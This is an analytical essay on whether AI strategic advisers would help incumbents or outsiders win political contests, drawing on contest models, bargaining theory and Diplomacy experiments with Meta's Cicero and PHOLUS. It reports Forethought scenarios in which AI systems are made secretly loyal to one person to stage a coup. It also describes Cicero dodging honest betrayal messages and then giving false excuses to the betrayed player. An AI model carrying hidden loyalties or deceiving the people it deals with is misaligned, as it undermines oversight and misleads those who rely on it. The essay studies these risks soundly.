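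They give several reasons why this could happen. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers at the frontier, and the first to automate its own research could pull far ahead. A government might merge the remaining projects for security. Inside a project, leaders could withhold the strongest systems from the public and then from most employees, and once AI did the research, few human colleagues would need access.

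For a head of state, exclusive access to superhuman AI would be like having a huge staff of excellent strategists who work for nobody else. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president brings all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps its best systems for himself. His party wins landslide victories with carefully targeted messages. He then uses AI to watch the population, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, invokes emergency powers, and finally dissolves the legislature. An AI adviser could have planned all of this for an opposition backbencher too, but the backbencher could have carried out only the election campaign, because the later steps required someone who already controlled prosecutors and security agencies.

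Forethought suggests that the leader of an AI laboratory, who has no police or votes, could use a lead in AI to raise money, buy more chips and lobby for restrictions on competitors. In another scenario, a fictional Dr Reeves runs a US government AI project and fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making all future AI systems secretly loyal to him. The army later buys drones and tanks built with those systems, and Reeves uses combat robots to surround the White House. The adviser contributed one idea, and the rest of the plan worked because Reeves controlled the project that supplied the army.

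### Which routes need only advice

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. A leader could have autonomous weapons designed to obey him personally, a developer could build hidden loyalties into them, an attacker could hack them, or someone could secretly manufacture a robot army. Advice alone is not enough for any of these, because each requires the weapons themselves. It could help a head of state argue for weapons that obey him, judge whether they would support a coup, or find a legal loophole that would get them to follow an unlawful order.

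Conventional coups and "backsliding", in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on his own power, come closer. Forethought expects exclusive access to help such a leader win large majorities, form alliances, exploit gaps in the law and weaken institutions while denying that he is doing so. Human supporters could carry out every step. Conventional coups can also be small. Forethought cites work by the political scientist Erica De Bruin showing that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and that ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Such small groups succeed if the rest of the army stays in barracks, and a skilled persuader could help by convincing officers that resistance is hopeless, but the plotters still need some soldiers to start the coup.

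The scenarios are illustrations, and Forethought does not measure how much better AI would be than a good human strategist. It says the size of any advantage in campaigning and deal-making is unclear, and it left seizing power by "super-persuasion" alone out of its analysis. Its argument is therefore strongest when applied to people who already hold power, and it hardly addresses what advice could do for someone who holds none.

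### The arithmetic of a contest

Economists often model such struggles with a formula that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work in 1980. Each side's effort produces a certain amount of competitive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the total. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) sets the strength that a contestant gets from effort x at a·xʳ, where a measures how efficiently the contestant uses effort and the exponent, called the elasticity, measures how strongly results respond to more of it. If we set the exponent to 1, treat effort as resources, and give an adviser only to the first side, its chance of winning is

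p₁ = a·r₁ / (a·r₁ + r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two sides' resources, and a is the factor by which better strategy multiplies the effect of the first side's resources. Suppose the first side has one unit and the second has four. Without an adviser (a = 1), the first side has a one in five chance of winning. If advice doubles the effect of its resources, its chance is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three. If advice quadruples the effect, its chance is one in two. If both sides have advisers that double the effect of their resources, the first side's chance is 2/(2 + 8), or one in five again.

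The weaker side would need a = 36 to reach a 90% chance. If only the stronger side had the adviser, with a = 4, the weaker side's chance would fall to about 6%. Forethought fears roughly this situation and recommends making strategic abilities public wherever possible. In the formula, sharing the adviser returns the weaker side's chance to one in five, but no higher.

The formula doesn't favour the strong as clearly as the third view suggests. Doubling the weaker side's strength raises its chance by 13 percentage points, from 20% to 33%, while doubling the stronger side's raises its chance by only 9, from 80% to 89%. Doubling adds most to the chance of a contender who starts at about 41%, and it takes one who starts at 1% to only 2%. So advice helps serious contenders most, including those who are somewhat behind, and helps fringe contenders very little.

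These results also depend on the exponent. With resources still at one against four, the weaker side's chances are:

| Exponent on resources | No adviser | a = 2 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (size matters less) | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 (size matters more) | 6% | 11% | 20% |

If the exponent is 2, a weaker side whose adviser quadruples its strength has only the same chance of winning as it would with no adviser and an exponent of 1. The right exponent for coalition talks is unknown.

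### What the formula leaves out

Some assets give their holders an advantage before anyone acts. A sitting prime minister stays in office until someone assembles the votes to remove her, and a party keeps its seats between elections. Economists call this a headstart, and *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (2025) analyses contests with and without one. In the example, a headstart that adds four units to the stronger side would cut the weaker side's chance of winning with a = 4 from 50% to 4/(4 + 4 + 4), or one in three.

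A more serious omission is that the formula ignores how third parties shift their support. One of the axioms from which that paper derives Tullock's formula implies that the odds between two contestants stay the same when a third drops out. Politics seldom works like this, because a party that gives up its own bid usually helps somebody else. Suppose the weaker side has one unit and its rival has four, and the weaker side persuades a faction with two of the rival's units to change sides. It now has three units against two, and a 60% chance of winning without any multiplier. This is close to what Cortés did in Mexico. The formula therefore understates what social skill can achieve when allies are available. It also misses the possibility that a side's winning streak will drive allies to its opponent.

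The formula takes effort as given too, although people decide how hard to compete. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) starts from a two-player version in which each contestant's effort counts in proportion to their ability. In theory, both make less effort as the gap in ability grows, because the weaker one is less likely to win and the stronger one knows this. If the two value the prize equally and effort has a constant cost, an ability ratio of four to one leads each to put in effort worth 16% of the prize's value, against 25% when they are equally able. An adviser that closed the gap would therefore lead both sides to put in more effort. The paper's stronger contestants did not behave as the theory predicts, possibly because they failed to foresee that weaker opponents would ease off. An incumbent who makes the same mistake will keep competing hard against a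 challenger who has eased off, which is another way for an existing lead to grow.

### Whether cheap advice helps outsiders most

The opposite claim is that outsiders have the most to gain. The strongest argument for it is that an AI adviser repeats much of what established politicians already hear from their staff, while a newcomer without staff might get a rough equivalent for the price of a subscription. Novices have gained in this way from PHOLUS in Diplomacy, and small campaigns can now produce material that once required an agency. In the formula, this adds to each side's resources instead of multiplying them. If advice added one unit to each side, a contest of one against four would become two against five, and the weaker side's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 29% even though its rival had the same adviser.

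The best argument for this view is that an adviser can recommend only moves that its user is able to make. A prime minister can offer ministries, choose when to announce a budget and tell officials to enforce a neglected rule. The leader of a party outside parliament can't do these things, but can write a better press release. Forethought adds that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, so cheap AI labour could let incumbents use powers they already have. The Rotman School of Management, writing about firms, argues that a strategy fails if managers do not accept it and that the strategist's formal authority affects credibility. Similarly, a minister who passes on an AI's plan gives it an authority that an outsider can't.

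People with money may also buy better advice. If an adviser's multiplier grows with the square root of its user's resources, a side with four units of resources has a multiplier of 2 and a side with one unit has a multiplier of 1. The weaker side's chance of winning then falls from one in five to one in nine. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the best systems become cheap and widely available, which experts on international politics disagree about.

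Alnajar, who reviewed *Geopolitics of AI*, a 2026 collection edited by Hal Brands, found this dispute throughout the book. Brands holds that American advantage is the basis of stability in an age of highly capable AI. Mark Leonard replies in a later chapter that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage". Alnajar notes that Brands also expects first movers to be overtaken eventually, but applies this to rivals' leads and not to America's. In the same collection, Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI may widen the gap between great and middle powers, though they also see obstacles to dominance by the leaders. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, combines the two positions. It describes AI capabilities spreading rapidly through commercial platforms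 and open-source software, while rivalry increasingly depends on chips, data centres, industrial coordination and institutions that can put AI to use.

The combined position seems the most persuasive for politics as well. Access to advice can spread quickly while the ability to act on it stays where it was. That favours outsiders in contests where the main obstacle is not knowing what to do, such as a first negotiation or a badly run local campaign, and incumbents where the obstacle is a lack of votes or officials. An adviser six months ahead of its competitors is of little use in a ten-year dispute, but it might still decide an election held during those six months, and the winner might then be able to change the electoral rules.

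### When every government has an adviser

If all sides have equally good advice, the formula returns everybody to their original chances, but it doesn't describe how the contest would unfold in the meantime. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, another chapter of the Brands collection, imagines nations competing through AI models that mostly play against other models. He set up strategic scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them respond to one another's moves, and discussed the results with them. The exercises suggested that AI agents would trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an opening, and that even models aware of the risks of escalation could get drawn into exchanges that spiralled towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because he ran relatively few scenarios with a few models.

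The future he describes goes well beyond advice. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategy entirely, but he also points to signs of "cognitive surrender", in which people faced with tiring and uncertain problems let a model do their thinking. Speed would make this more tempting. At 40 moves a day, a leader awake for 16 hours would have to judge one every 24 minutes. She would fall behind if she read each recommendation carefully, and if she stopped reading them, her adviser would in effect be deciding for her.

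A faster contest would probably favour larger states. A small country's adviser might find forty good moves a day, but its foreign ministry may have only enough diplomats to make three of them. Mazarr's models could exchange moves without diplomats, budgets or a parliament, so his exercises can't show how much these constraints would slow a real government.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a formal model of firms that let AI agents choose their strategies, suggests a calmer outcome. The agents predict how different business models will perform, pick one and learn from the result. Their forecasts eventually become accurate for the options they choose, so they stop switching, even though untried options may be better. The resulting stable market can keep profits high. This result may not carry over to diplomacy, because companies can all be profitable at once, whereas Mazarr's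 governments want an advantage over one another. It may fit coalition politics better. If every party's AI adviser had learned from the same few successful alliances, the parties that usually govern would go on governing until somebody tried a combination that none of the advisers had been able to learn about.

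## How much negotiating skill can win in theory

All three views depend partly on how much a skilled negotiator can get out of somebody who is free to refuse. Economists have modelled bargaining since the 1950s, but they have mostly left skill out. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) assumes that the two sides are highly rational, know each other's preferences and are "equal in bargaining skill". *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) lists "How can I improve my bargaining skills?" among the questions its approach deliberately excludes. Economists' models are still useful here because some of the limits they place on what a negotiator can win hold at any level of skill.

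### Two parties and a hundred points

Suppose the Social Democrats in the invented parliament have ruled themselves out of government, so the Centre and the Conservatives must either agree or face a new election. The ministries and policies they could share are worth 100 points in total. Their outside options are what they expect from an election, which is 20 points for the Centre and 40 for the Conservatives. The surplus is the remaining 40 points, and the bargaining range for the Centre runs from 20 to 60 points.

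Nash showed that a few plausible conditions lead to a single answer, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. If the Centre gets x, that product is (x − 20)(60 − x), which is largest when x is 40. The Centre therefore gets 40 and the Conservatives 60, each 20 more than with no deal.

One of Nash's conditions is that two sides in identical positions get identical results, which he read as equality of skill. Economists who want skill to vary can drop it and give the Centre a fraction α of the surplus:

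x = 20 + 40α

An average negotiator, with α at one half, gets 40. An excellent one who takes three quarters of the surplus gets 50, and a perfect one gets 60. No negotiator can get more than 60, because the Conservatives would then prefer the election. So if the Centre's leader is an average negotiator, even a superhuman adviser can add at most 20 points here, and an excellent human adviser might have added 10 of those.

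She may also find the last few points the hardest to win. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

### Patience and the right to leave

Nash did not describe how the two sides arrive at their deal. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, had two players take turns to propose a division of a pie, with no limit on the number of rounds. In the best-known version, each player values a deal next round at a fraction of the same deal today, δ₁ for the first player and δ₂ for the second. A sensible proposer offers exactly what the other could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If x is what the first player keeps when proposing, and y is what the second keeps when proposing, then

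1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

and therefore

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If we ignore the election and the Centre proposes first, it gets 53% of the deal when each week of delay reduces the deal's value by 10% for both sides. It gets 69% if it loses only 5% a week while the Conservatives still lose 10%, and 34% if those rates are reversed. When offers follow one another quickly, going first hardly matters, and a side that loses value half as fast as the other gets two thirds of the deal.

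The players in this model are equally eloquent and agree on the first offer. Advice can still affect the result, because a party's patience depends partly on its circumstances. For example, the Centre leader could postpone her party conference until after the talks and save the hardest issue for the week when the Conservatives most need an answer.

The exact shares are less reliable than the general lesson about patience. Rubinstein also considered a version in which each player pays a fixed cost for every round of bargaining. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it gets everything, however small the difference. No real party would give up everything because its costs were slightly higher.

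Real negotiators can also walk out, but a better outside option may not get them a better deal. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) implies that an outside option makes no difference unless its holder would do better by using it than by continuing to bargain. Two equally patient parties trading quick offers would each get 50 points, even if the Centre's outside option were worth 20 and the Conservatives' 40. The Conservatives could threaten an election, but the Centre would ignore them, since they would be giving up 50 points for 40. Raising the Centre's option from 20 to 40 would change nothing, while raising it to 55 would bring the Centre 55. The conventional prediction puts the outside options into Nash's formula as the no-deal result, so the same rise from 20 to 40 would increase the Centre's share from 40 to 50. In the laboratory, the paper's prediction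 did well against the conventional one.

The principle depends on the rules of bargaining, however. It assumes that a party can leave only after hearing and rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues mention a variant for deals made quickly by telephone, in which a player can leave as soon as the other refuses. That variant has several equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone), and in some of them a "final offer" is believable. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, by Abreu and Manea, analyses a seller with two possible buyers. If one buyer values the goods at 100 and the other at 60, the principle predicts a price of 60, but other equilibria allow any price from 50 to 100. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* finds similar ambiguity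 when only one side can leave.

When several outcomes are possible, the result depends on what each side expects the other to accept, and a persuasive negotiator might influence those expectations. Nash's version also makes more sense if talks can collapse by accident, because each side's fallback then always matters. In all these cases, the Conservatives would still refuse any deal worth less to them than the election.

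### Commitments

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that the final figure within the range often depends on who can bind themselves. In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he merely claims that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than he is willing to pay. His limit really is $16,000 now, and the seller can accept that or keep the house.

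The Centre leader could try something similar by having her party conference forbid her to join a government for less than 59 points. The Conservatives would get 41, one more than from an election, and would accept if they believed the conference's decision was final. She would take nearly the whole surplus without being especially clever or charming. Schelling described union officials doing much the same when they stir up their members before wage talks.

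Schelling denied that intelligence or skill in debate is a general advantage in bargaining. A sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as stubborn as someone who really is stubborn. This could be a problem for a leader known for consulting a brilliant AI, because the other side will assume that she has already worked out what to do if she has to give way. Schelling also pointed out that an agent whose instructions nobody can change is in a strong position. An AI delegate with fixed limits could be such an agent, but an AI adviser leaves the decision with the leader, who can still concede.

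Commitments carry risks as well. If the Conservatives' conference votes the same weekend to accept nothing below 55, the two demands add up to 114 and there is no deal. The Conservatives might also persuade the Centre's members to release her, just as the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. And some politicians have no conference or public that could credibly bind them. Binmore and colleagues share Schelling's doubts about how often people can bind themselves, so they study only threats that a player would want to carry out.

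### Why asking is not enough

So far both sides have known each other's limits. In politics they have to guess, and a superhuman adviser may help most by guessing well. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagined two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If state A can make a demand of state B and knows B's costs, it asks for $70, and B accepts.

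War becomes possible when A is unsure of B's resolve. Suppose, using invented numbers, there is one chance in four that war would cost B only $5, in which case B will fight rather than accept less than $45. A demand of $55 always succeeds. A demand of $70 succeeds three times in four and otherwise leads to a war worth $30 to A, for an average of $60. A therefore demands $70 and accepts a 25% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid. An adviser that could always tell which kind of opponent A faced would raise A's average to $66.25 and remove the risk of war.

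Fearon showed that if B can lie without consequence, A learns nothing by asking whether B would fight. If some reply led A to demand less, B would give that reply whether or not it was true. A learns only from signals that a less determined state would hesitate to send, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. These signals can themselves make war more likely.

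Fearon's main example is July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. This had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but Russia would have had a reason to issue it even if it had been bluffing.

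An AI adviser that studies what rival politicians say has the same problem, because they choose their words with her in mind. It might learn more from things that are harder to fake, such as a party's debts, its record of backing down or a rebellion among its members. Fearon's proof applies to rational opponents who control what they reveal, but politicians and their staff often reveal things by accident. Social skill could therefore recover some of that $6.25, but nobody can say from theory how much.

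Knowing more than the other side doesn't guarantee a better deal. Before they went to war in 1904, Japan had far better intelligence than Russia about their relative strength in north-east Asia. Japan's chief of staff put the chance of victory at about fifty-fifty, while Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win. Most historians think Japan would have compromised, but it could not convince Russia of the danger, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims about the quality of Japan's army. A party leader whose private polling predicts a good election result can at least publish the poll, though her rivals may suspect that she has hidden less favourable ones.

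Some deals fail even when nobody is hiding anything. If the Centre and the Conservatives both insist on the premiership, they could each hold it for two years. Fearon thought that most prizes that seem indivisible can be divided in some such way. Powell (2006) argued that the problem in these cases is commitment. Whoever goes first will be prime minister when the time comes to hand over and may find a reason to stay. An adviser might help design a guarantee, but it cannot make a promise trustworthy if whoever makes it will later have the motive and the power to break it.

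### Changing the deal itself

Schelling deliberately left aside what he called the "efficiency" part of bargaining, the search for changes that benefit both sides. Nash gave an example in which Bill and Jack have no money, only small possessions that they value differently. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale. If they had noticed only the most obvious trade, Bill's book for Jack's pen, Bill would have gained 8 and Jack 3.

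Two people could find the best exchange of nine items with pencil and paper, but a coalition agreement may contain hundreds of items, so an adviser able to search more of the possible exchanges would help. Finding an exchange that benefits both sides is also easier than winning a larger share of a fixed total, because the other side has no reason to resist once it understands the benefit.

The other way to escape the limit is to change what happens if the talks fail. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to situations where the parties can make threats. The table uses his original formula to compare three improvements in the Centre's position, each worth 20 points. The last column shows the most a perfect negotiator could get.

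| Situation | Centre's share at equal skill | Centre's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position: 100 to divide, outside options 20 and 40 | 40 | 60 |
| The Centre's outside option rises to 40 | 50 | 60 |
| The Conservatives' outside option falls to 20 | 50 | 80 |
| The parties find another 20 points of joint gains | 50 | 80 |

When both sides are equally skilled, each change gains the Centre ten points, the same as turning an average negotiator into an excellent one. But a perfect negotiator gains nothing from a better outside option of her own, because she was already taking everything the Conservatives would give up. She benefits only from a larger total or from a rival with worse alternatives. The Conservatives may not mind a larger total, since at equal skill they would get 70 of the 120 points, but they would certainly object to having their alternatives spoiled and might try to spoil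 the Centre's in return.

Advice can also save deals that false hopes would otherwise prevent. If each of Fearon's two states is sure it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon traced such disagreements between fully rational leaders to private information, but accepted that ordinary analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Two parties that both expect to gain seats in a new election are in the same position, and a more honest forecaster could help at least one of them.

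### Adding a third party

Negotiating skill can win much more when a majority can act without everyone's consent. Suppose the Social Democrats change their minds about joining a government. Any two of the three large parties can now govern without the Greens, so the Conservatives (58 seats), the Social Democrats (45) and the Centre (31) are in equal positions.

Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) models talks like these by specifying who may make a proposal and how members vote on it. In the simplest three-player version, a lottery picks one party to propose a division of the 100 points. If two parties vote for it, the division is final, and otherwise the lottery picks again.

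In a stable pattern where three patient parties behave alike, each can expect an average of a third before each lottery. A party that rejects an offer returns to that position, so an offer of 33 is just enough to win its vote. The proposer needs only one such vote, so it keeps 67, gives its partner 33 and leaves the third party with nothing. Giving a second partner 33 would reduce the proposer's share without adding to its power. The political scientist William Riker developed this idea into a general principle about the size of coalitions.

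The proposer's 67 is more than a perfect negotiator could get in the original two-party talks, because here two other parties can shut the Conservatives out entirely. In the two-party talks, the Conservatives had a veto and would never accept less than 40.

Social skill can also make more difference here than between two patient players, where it hardly mattered who went first. A party that does not propose has an even chance of receiving the 33 or nothing, an average of about 17. Helping the Centre leader propose first would therefore gain her 50 points on average. If she could not go first, making sure that the proposer chose her as a partner would gain her about 17. In the model, a lottery decides who proposes and which partner is chosen. In real coalition talks, this may depend on who phones whom on election night, whom the head of state invites to form a government, and which leaders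 can stand each other.

The number of seats each party holds still determines how much room she has to negotiate. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) studied a similar game in which players have different numbers of votes, and found that a player's power is usually proportional to its votes, because smaller blocs can replace larger ones. The Centre, with 31 seats, is as strong as its two larger rivals only because the Greens, the one party smaller than it, are two seats short of giving the Conservatives a majority. If two of the Centre's seats went to the Greens, the Conservatives and Greens would have exactly 76 seats together, while the Centre and the Social Democrats would have only 74. The Conservatives could then choose among three partners, and the other parties could keep them out only by all agreeing, so the Centre leader would lose more bargaining power than most advisers could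 win back.

### Why majorities come apart

The bargain in Baron and Ferejohn's model is stable because the vote ends the game. Suppose any party can reopen it. The Centre starts with 67 points, the Conservatives with 33 and the Social Democrats with none. The Social Democrats offer the Conservatives an even split, which gives both parties more than they had. The Centre, now with nothing, offers the Social Democrats 60 and keeps 40. The Conservatives then offer the Centre an even split. After three changes of government, the original partners are back together and the Centre has lost 17 points.

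No division of the points can prevent this, because at least one party must get something, and the other two can always take it and share it.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when a vote covers several issues at once, such as tax, defence and farm policy, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any starting point to almost any other under fairly weak assumptions. McKelvey added that whoever controls the order of votes can usually reach nearly any result, including one that everybody likes less than another available option.

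For example, suppose the Conservatives and Social Democrats have 33 points each and the Centre has 34, and the Centre's leader controls the agenda. She first proposes 50 for the Conservatives, 5 for the Social Democrats and 45 for herself, and the Conservatives vote with her. She then proposes nothing for the Conservatives, 10 for the Social Democrats and 90 for herself. The Social Democrats, who now have only 5, vote with her, so she has gone from 34 to 90 in two votes. If somebody else then proposed 20 for each party, with the remaining 40 points wasted, the Conservatives and Social Democrats would pass it, and all three parties would end up worse off than at the start.

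*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out several conditions that her trick depends on. She must know everyone's preferences and be free to add proposals as she goes, and the others must vote for whatever they prefer at each step without looking ahead. The Conservatives would not have supported her first proposal if they had foreseen the second, and even a modest AI adviser would have warned them. British and American parliamentary procedure also normally puts the status quo to the vote last. The plan that gives her 90 would then face the original division in the final vote and lose by two parties to one. The best she could get through is 66 for herself and 34 for the Social Democrats, almost exactly the proposer's share in Baron and Ferejohn's game.

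Policy disputes have an extra source of stability. Feld and colleagues showed that when voters' ideal policies are spread fairly evenly around a centre, an agenda-setter can easily move the outcome towards the centre, but needs a long and erratic series of votes to move it far away. Feld and Grofman note in *Partial single peakedness* that observers of real decisions very rarely find cyclical majorities, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Dividing ministries is more like dividing money, which has no such centre, so there is probably more intrigue over ministries than over the tax rate.

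Baron and Ferejohn found a stable result because they included the legislature's rules, and a model of majority voting without rules has no stable result. A politician who has assembled a majority therefore has good reason to hold the vote quickly and make it hard to reopen. Until she does, the party she left out can offer her partner more than 33 points and still come out ahead. She might give her partner 45 points instead, which would force the excluded party to offer more but could not rule out a better offer. An adviser could tell her how much to offer and warn her when the excluded party has started contacting her partner.

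## Diplomacy experiments with an AI adviser

Measuring the skill that economists' bargaining models leave out requires a contest that people can play many times under the same rules. Researchers have often used Diplomacy, a board game that Allan Calhamer published in 1959. Players bargain in private and make and break promises as they like. At the end of every game year, anyone can count each player's gains.

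### How the game works

Seven players each run a European power in 1901: Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map contains 34 supply centres, such as Vienna and Rome. A player can keep one army or fleet for every centre they hold, and a player who holds 18 at the end of a year wins. Every power starts with three units except Russia, which starts with four. Players usually take the 12 neutral centres within the first few moves, and after that they can gain centres only from each other.

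Every turn starts with private talks, but no rule makes players keep their promises. All the players then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. There are no dice and all units are equally strong, so a lone Austrian army that attacks a lone Russian one achieves nothing. If a Turkish army next door supports the attack, Austria has two units against one and the Russians must retreat. The Austrian player has to talk the Turkish player into helping, and won't know until the orders are revealed whether Turkey has helped or has marched into Austria instead.

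Calhamer took part of the idea for Diplomacy from the card game Hearts, in which the other players benefit from teaming up against whoever is ahead. About half of all Diplomacy games end in a draw.

### Cicero, a planner that could talk

In 2022 a team at Meta secretly entered an AI called Cicero in an online Diplomacy league. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that over 40 games Cicero scored more than twice the average of the human players and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Cicero was the first AI to reach a human level at the full game, including conversation.

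Cicero joined a planning engine to a fairly small language model. The engine used the board and the conversations so far to predict what every other player would do, and chose Cicero's best orders in response. It also chose orders for the player Cicero was messaging, picking whichever suited Cicero best among those the player might plausibly accept. The language model then wrote a message that fitted both sets of orders, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away. Cicero revised the plan every time it sent or received a message.

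The language model learned to write such messages from 12.9 million that people had sent in 40,408 online games. The planning engine learned partly through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can produce a strategy that nobody can beat on average. But Diplomacy players also need allies, and a program that has played only against itself may act in ways that human allies don't understand. An earlier Meta program was superhuman at two-player Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, even without conversation. The team therefore penalised Cicero during training for straying too far from human play.

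Cicero was more honest than many human players, because its messages had to match the orders it meant to give. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, its filters rejected every honest message about a planned betrayal, so it stopped writing to the player it planned to betray (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). Next turn it would often apologise for not having seen that player's message in time. People frequently forgave it and kept cooperating, but the excuse stopped working if Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person.

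### How much was talk worth?

The league result did not show whether Cicero won by negotiating well or by moving its armies well. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, separated the two by having Cicero play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three used ordinary language in a third of the games, could send only messages about game moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest.

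Playing as France, the strongest power, added 2.8 supply centres compared with playing as Russia, the median one (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of messaging, which was restricted to game moves, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Messaging may therefore have added nothing, and even the top of its interval is only about a third of France's advantage over Russia.

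This probably understates how much talk can achieve between people. All seven copies had the same planning engine, so each could already predict much of what the others would do and learned little from messages confirming it. Each of the three copies that could talk also had only two others that could answer. A second set of games showed that Cicero was not especially persuasive or easy to persuade.

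For those games, Wongkamjan and colleagues recruited experienced players to face Cicero, with two to four people in each game and Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20 of the 24. Everyone entered their planned orders before the talks began, so the researchers could see when a player dropped a plan and did what somebody else had suggested. People and Cicero tried this kind of persuasion equally often, in about 8% of their messages, but with different success:

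| Who was persuading | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The software that counted these cases made mistakes (about a fifth of the attempts it flagged were false alarms), but the gap between 21% and 11% is wide. Prejudice against machines may explain some of it. The players knew that machines were in the game, and by the end they were good at spotting them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although Cicero seems to have broken its promises less often than the human players did. If people discount what a machine tells them, a human player who passes on its ideas might do better than the machine.

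Cicero's planning mattered far more than its conversation. People who played Austria, which has a difficult position in the middle of the map, finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres, while Cicero averaged 7.9. As France, people averaged 6.7 and Cicero 7.7. These averages are rough because there were only a few games per country, but the gap for Austria is more than twice the value of playing France in the self-play games. Position decided most of the outcome when every player planned equally well, but a poor position was no great handicap to a player who planned much better than the others.

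Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from a large collection of human games for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and paying compliments. Players who used each of the eight more often tended to gain more centres that game year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation in gains. A player who is doing well may have more neighbours to talk to, so Li and colleagues also compared eventual winners with losers who held the same number of centres. The winners still used more of the tactics, but this can't rule out that better planners also write more.

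### Turning Cicero into an adviser

Cicero played as an AI delegate. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned it into an adviser called PHOLUS, which showed a player the orders and messages Cicero would have chosen in their place. PHOLUS worked much like the Advisor in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiment, except that it updated its suggestions whenever the player sent a message.

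Forty-one people took part in 12 games, with two to five people in each. The novices came from university board-game clubs and had never played Diplomacy, while the veterans came from online Diplomacy sites and tournaments. Each turn lasted ten minutes and began with a random draw that decided whether a player would see suggested orders, suggested messages, both or neither. Gu and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each kind of advice affected the number of centres a player gained that turn, controlling for the player's country and experience and the stage of the game.

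Players who saw suggested orders did slightly better, and those who saw both orders and messages did best. Turns without advice had a coefficient of about −0.05 centres, which would add up to 0.7 of a centre if it held for all 14 turns of a typical game. That is a quarter of what playing France was worth in Cicero's games against itself. Players who saw only suggested messages did worse, perhaps because reading them took time away from planning, or perhaps by chance.

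Gu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these estimates in the text. Their 1,070 player turns came from 41 people in 12 games, and one player's turns are far from independent of each other. The regression also used a method that pulls small estimates towards zero, so the real effect of advice could be larger. And because the draw changed every turn, a player without advice on one turn could still use what PHOLUS had suggested on the turn before. That would make the difference between advised and unadvised turns smaller than the benefit of having an adviser throughout.

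The players turned down most of what PHOLUS offered:

| | Suggested orders accepted | Suggested messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These figures leave out advice that players reworded. PHOLUS suggested that one player write "bounce in Galicia again?", and the player sent "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?" (A bounce is a deliberate stand-off that keeps both sides out of a territory.) Gu and colleagues found many similar cases. Veterans also reported that the suggested orders were often ones they already had in mind, so they had nothing to accept.

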